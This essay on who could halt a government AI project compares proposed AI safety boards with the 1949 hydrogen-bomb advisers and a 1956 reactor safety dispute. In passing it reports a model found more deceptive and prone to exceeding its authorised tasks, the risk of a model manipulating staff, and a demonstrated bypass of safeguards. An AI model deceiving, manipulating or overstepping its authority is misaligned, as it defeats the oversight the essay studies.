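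The United States has not put its leading AI developers into a single government project. But some writers want or expect such a project, and one proposal describes in detail who could halt its work.

### What AI writers have taken from the bomb

AI writers have looked more often to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, than to the hydrogen bomb. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) advised developers to read that history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map. He pointed out that the world was not on the brink of total war, AI was not itself a weapon, and companies might matter more than national programs. He hoped that AI would therefore escape an arms race.

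That hope looks less realistic now. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of intellectual work. This was the commission's top recommendation, according to Katzke and Futerman's essay *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

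*Notes on Dark Sun*, a commentary on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, argues for comparing AI with the bomb's development. By 1949 the United States had a powerful new technology and was scaling it up. It was racing a communist rival, its secrets had leaked, and it was short of computing power. These similarities are real, but they concern the race rather than the role of the advisers.

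In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared the jump in power from atomic to hydrogen bombs with the jump from AGI to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). He drew no lesson there about advice or restraint.

Other writers do draw that lesson, sometimes from shaky history. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* says the United States castigated Oppenheimer and set off an arms race by developing hydrogen bombs, but the Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb of its own. An essay in The Atlantic urges AI developers to demand limits as the early nuclear experts did. It attributes Oppenheimer's downfall partly to concerns he expressed in public, but the advice his security board held against him was secret. An adviser inside a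 classified AI project would also have to give advice in secret and could not appeal to the public.

*Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories* likens Teller and Strauss to the leaders of today's AI companies, and concludes that "ironclad treaties" should bind such decisions. But a treaty requires the rival's agreement, and Stalin probably would not have given it.

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, opened a talk on superintelligence with the Bravo test, whose designers had badly underestimated its yield. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, they did so because Los Alamos had measured the lithium in the fuel with a technique that missed an important reaction in lithium-7, which made up 60 percent of the lithium. The experts did not know about the reaction, and no official had overruled them. An AI safety body could make the same kind of mistake.

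### Who could stop a government AI project?

People want a government AI project for different reasons. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for one because of espionage, describing the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that market incentives have turned both companies away from the public interest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has mused that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

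Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should create one, but sets out how people inside it could stop a training run, the long computation that produces a model:

1. Any member of the technical staff who suspects extreme and imminent danger tells a designated colleague, who halts the run. That colleague stays away from the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
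2. Within the hour, the person who asked for the halt might have to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams.
3. If those teams find the threat credible, they pass it within several more hours to a safety board and a senior official in the executive branch.
4. The board decides whether to resume. The technical staff must first give it a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that going on would be safe.

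The president could also order an immediate halt. Because the data centre would have no outside connection, the order would go through the same designated colleague.

The board would consist of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. They would vote before training began, again after its first stage, before the project used a model internally, and before it gave a model access to more systems or data. Each step would require a supermajority, though Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the threshold. On a board of five, a two-thirds rule would require four votes to continue, so any two members could block. In November 1949 only two of the five commissioners favoured going ahead with the Super, and Truman could ignore the other three.

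These rules make it easy to stop and hard to continue. But Hastings-Woodhouse does not cover the situation Truman was in, where a president wants to proceed and the experts object. She does not say whether the president could overrule the board, and she does not require anyone to record an override or report it to Congress. She does suggest a special inspector general for the project. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and those reports become public within 60 days with the secret parts removed. Congress might learn of an override from a report like these, but perhaps not until months after the project had trained the model.

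Hastings-Woodhouse compares her board with the Interim Committee of 1945. That committee took non-binding advice from Oppenheimer's scientific panel, whose four physicists were not full members of the committee. The General Advisory Committee would be a more useful comparison, because it gave the government advice the president did not want.

Recent American proposals mostly concern private companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes a federal framework, published by OpenAI in June 2026, under which a government evaluator could not block a model's release. That evaluator would be in much the same position as the Committee. Under a rival framework, the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

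Other plans rely on foreign partners. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the philosopher William MacAskill expects coalition members to demand checks and balances because each would fear domination by the others. He adds in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* that pooling resources might produce a larger lead and so more room to pause. Another Forethought proposal has the United States pause for one month when AI crosses agreed thresholds and convene other countries to draft treaties. A safety body would then not have to win the argument for a pause during a crisis, although the proposal leaves enforcement uncertain.

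AI development may never be concentrated in one project that a government could stop. In *Soft nationalization* (2024), Cheng and Katzke argue that the government is more likely to gain control of AI companies gradually than to merge them. They cite more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. In 1949 the Commission owned every plant that could make material for a bomb, so stopping the Super would have taken one order. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a government that wanted to halt AI development would first need to monitor training throughout its territory.

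### Where the cases are alike

Fear of a rival would probably put the same kind of pressure on a safety body. In 1949 Lawrence and Alvarez, who were promoting an American program, told McMahon that the Soviets were probably giving the Super top priority. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate intelligence body to follow Chinese progress, so that the people building AGI cannot exaggerate it to justify going faster. This is a sensible rule. Lawrence and Alvarez guessed right, but ten years later American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, about a tenth of the American number.

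A government AI project would also involve secrecy, as the hydrogen bomb decision did. Katzke and Futerman expect that a crash program would develop superintelligence without public input or democratic oversight, and think the public would understand the consequences too late. The Committee's members kept their advice confidential while the bomb's supporters lobbied inside the government. Members of an AI safety board would presumably face similar confidentiality rules, and binding votes would help them more than the right to write a secret report.

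The review of the Super was hurried and may have had little influence on Truman's decision. *Notes on Dark Sun* quotes the diary of Eben Ayers, Truman's assistant press secretary. Four days after the announcement, Ayers wrote that Truman said there had been no decision to make, because the previous autumn's $300 million for the Commission had settled it. Souers said in 1954 that the White House wanted to show the country an "orderly process", and that he was sure Truman had made up his mind at the beginning. Both accounts fit the rule of thumb that Manley, the Committee's secretary, took from Washington: "You make a decision and then do the staff work." But both date from after the decision, when Truman had reason to seem decisive, so they do not establish when he made it.

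AI companies have shortened their reviews under competition. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Brundage wrote that companies had sometimes held models back for many months, but that outside testers now typically had a few days to a few weeks. Fixed checkpoints like those Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would guarantee a review, but officials might not read it with open minds.

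Officials could also punish advisers later, as they did Oppenheimer. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes having someone else represent dissenting staff so that they can stay anonymous, because fear of retaliation has often kept government employees from using existing dissent channels. It is also unclear whether whistleblower law covers those channels. Anonymity might protect a junior engineer, but not a board member whose vote everyone knew. A rule against punishing dissent might not have saved Oppenheimer either, because the Commission denied that it was punishing him for his advice and cited his past instead.

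### Where they differ

The Committee might not have been able to stop the Super even if Congress had given it the powers that Hastings-Woodhouse wants for her board. She limits the board to technical safety and leaves strategy and diplomacy to others, although she admits that the line between them is not sharp. The Committee's main objections were moral, military and diplomatic. Only the worry about radioactive pollution would clearly have fallen within the board's authority, and new calculations soon weakened that worry.

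An AI safety board could claim more authority than the Committee, because controlling a system is a technical question. But its experts would have a weaker basis for their estimates. The Committee could estimate the odds of building the Super by a given date, and its forecast was good. Nuclear regulators can require a reactor design to keep the expected rate of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. No comparable method exists for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. If her board applied its standard strictly, it might repeatedly refuse approval, and a president who feared losing a race would soon want a way around it.

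Detecting a rival's progress is also a different problem with AI than with the hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge without inspectors because a hydrogen bomb test would scatter debris that aircraft could collect. Kreps argues that AI has no such visible signs, since progress lies in data, private code and computing clusters. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need so much computing power and electricity that intelligence agencies could find it fairly easily.

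Both can be right, because an agency might see that a rival had built an enormous data centre without knowing what the rival was training there. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that even inspectors inside it would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from forbidden computations. The Americans might therefore miss a rival's success in AI even after detecting its preparations. In 1949 they could detect a successful test, but not the years of preparation before it.

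This is closer to the problem that American planners faced in 1946, when they concluded that a ban on military atomic work could not rely on inspection alone, partly because countries also wanted atomic energy for peaceful uses. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national laboratory to develop better methods, including controls built into AI chips. According to one proposal she describes, convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work. Until such methods exist, a safety body that recommended a pause could not promise the president much warning if a rival carried on.

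A short delay might also do more harm in an AI project. York could argue that a Soviet lead of a few months would have made little difference, because it took so long to turn a test into an arsenal. Aschenbrenner expects AI to take over AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less. If he is right, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and the temptation to overrule a safety body would be greater than in 1950. Katzke and Futerman reply that a system powerful enough to decide a military contest would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Their argument increases the potential harm from wrongly overruling a safety body as much as Aschenbrenner's increases the potential harm from a pause.

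### A reactor near Detroit

In 1956, when Strauss was chairman, the Commission overruled a different group of advisers, its reactor safety committee. A company led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental power reactor, called Fermi, on Lake Erie about thirty miles from Detroit. The committee did not think it had enough information to be sure that the company could run the reactor there without endangering the public. The Commission allowed construction anyway, on condition that the company resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor.

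Thomas Murray, the commissioner who in 1954 had defended an adviser's right to be unenthusiastic, told Congress about the doubts. In 1957 Congress made the reactor safety committee permanent by law. The law required the committee to review each application for a power reactor, and required the Commission to make the committee's report public except for any classified parts.

| Body | Could it stop the work? | Who could go against its advice? | Would the public find out? |
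|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee, 1949 | No | The Commission or the president | Not by right |
| Reactor safety committee, 1956 | No | The Commission | Not by right |
| Reactor safety committee, from 1957 | No | The Commission | Yes, except for classified parts |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's AI safety board | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |

The reactor case is closer to AI safety in one important way, in that the experts were judging whether the builders could keep a machine under control. Their doubts were reasonable. In 1966 a piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the reactor's fuel melted, although nobody was hurt.

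Congress made the Commission's disagreements with the reactor committee public, which gave opponents something to use, but it did not give the committee a veto. Publishing such disagreements would help an AI safety body only if people outside the project shared its worries. In 1950 the Joint Committee wanted the hydrogen bomb built faster, so publishing the General Advisory Committee's report might have changed nothing. The exception for classified material could also cover almost everything in a secret AI project.

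### A company that held back its own model

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

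This shows that a developer with strong competitors can still act on an internal warning, so the Super does not prove that safety advice always loses in a race. But OpenAI was deciding whether to release a model it had already built, whereas Truman was deciding whether to build the bomb. OpenAI's leaders also seem to have agreed with the warning, so the case does not show what happens when leaders want to overrule one.

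A state project would have different reasons to hurry. OpenAI risked losing customers for a while, but it could release another model later, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). A president might fear a permanent military disadvantage. But a state project would not need to sell anything, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single project could set one standard without worrying about less careful domestic competitors. Company restraint also has limits. Brundage points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do.

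### Should the president have the last word?

There is a good democratic argument for letting the president overrule a safety body. Voters can remove a president but not a board of experts. The president also has to weigh military, diplomatic and economic risks that the board would not consider. a16z's *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026), an essay from a venture capital firm, treats it as obvious that political leaders, not the people who build a weapon, decide how to use it. *Notes on Dark Sun* asks in a footnote why the scientists of 1949 should have had a say at all, when the Joint Chiefs were the experts on defence.

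The history supports part of this. The Committee's advice was weakest on Soviet intentions, which Acheson judged better. If that advice had been binding, eight unelected men could have committed the country to a policy based on a mistaken hope about Stalin.

Choosing the experts would be political too. Hastings-Woodhouse wants board members who understand catastrophic AI risks, but she cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which familiarity with such risks strongly predicted how serious respondents thought the risks were. A president or Congress could therefore largely decide the board's answers by choosing its members. A president who could dismiss members at will could do the same without formally overruling anyone.

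However, Truman overruled his advisers on whether the country should have the Super, which an elected official had every right to decide. He did not reject a technical finding, since he accepted that the bomb would probably work. If an AI safety board found that nobody could show a system was controllable, the president could decide that the risk was worth taking, but that decision would not make the system safer. The 1950 case is not an example of a president overruling experts on that kind of question. Katzke and Futerman add that a successful project could weaken the democratic checks that justify the president's authority, since whoever controlled a superintelligence might be able to ignore Congress and the courts.

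A president could keep the final decision but be required to explain it. The Department of Energy must respond to recommendations from the safety board that oversees its nuclear weapons plants, but it does not have to accept them. A similar duty in 1950 would have required Truman to respond to the Committee's report, including the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed. No official developed that proposal for him.

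Explanations matter just as much when the government wants to stop a release and the developer wants to continue. On 12 June 2026 the government suspended Anthropic's newest models three days after their public release, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). It cited a demonstrated way around their safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic added a new safeguard and had restored access everywhere by 1 July. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) complained that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". Without a stated reason, nobody outside the government can tell whether it is responding to a real danger or using safety as a pretext.
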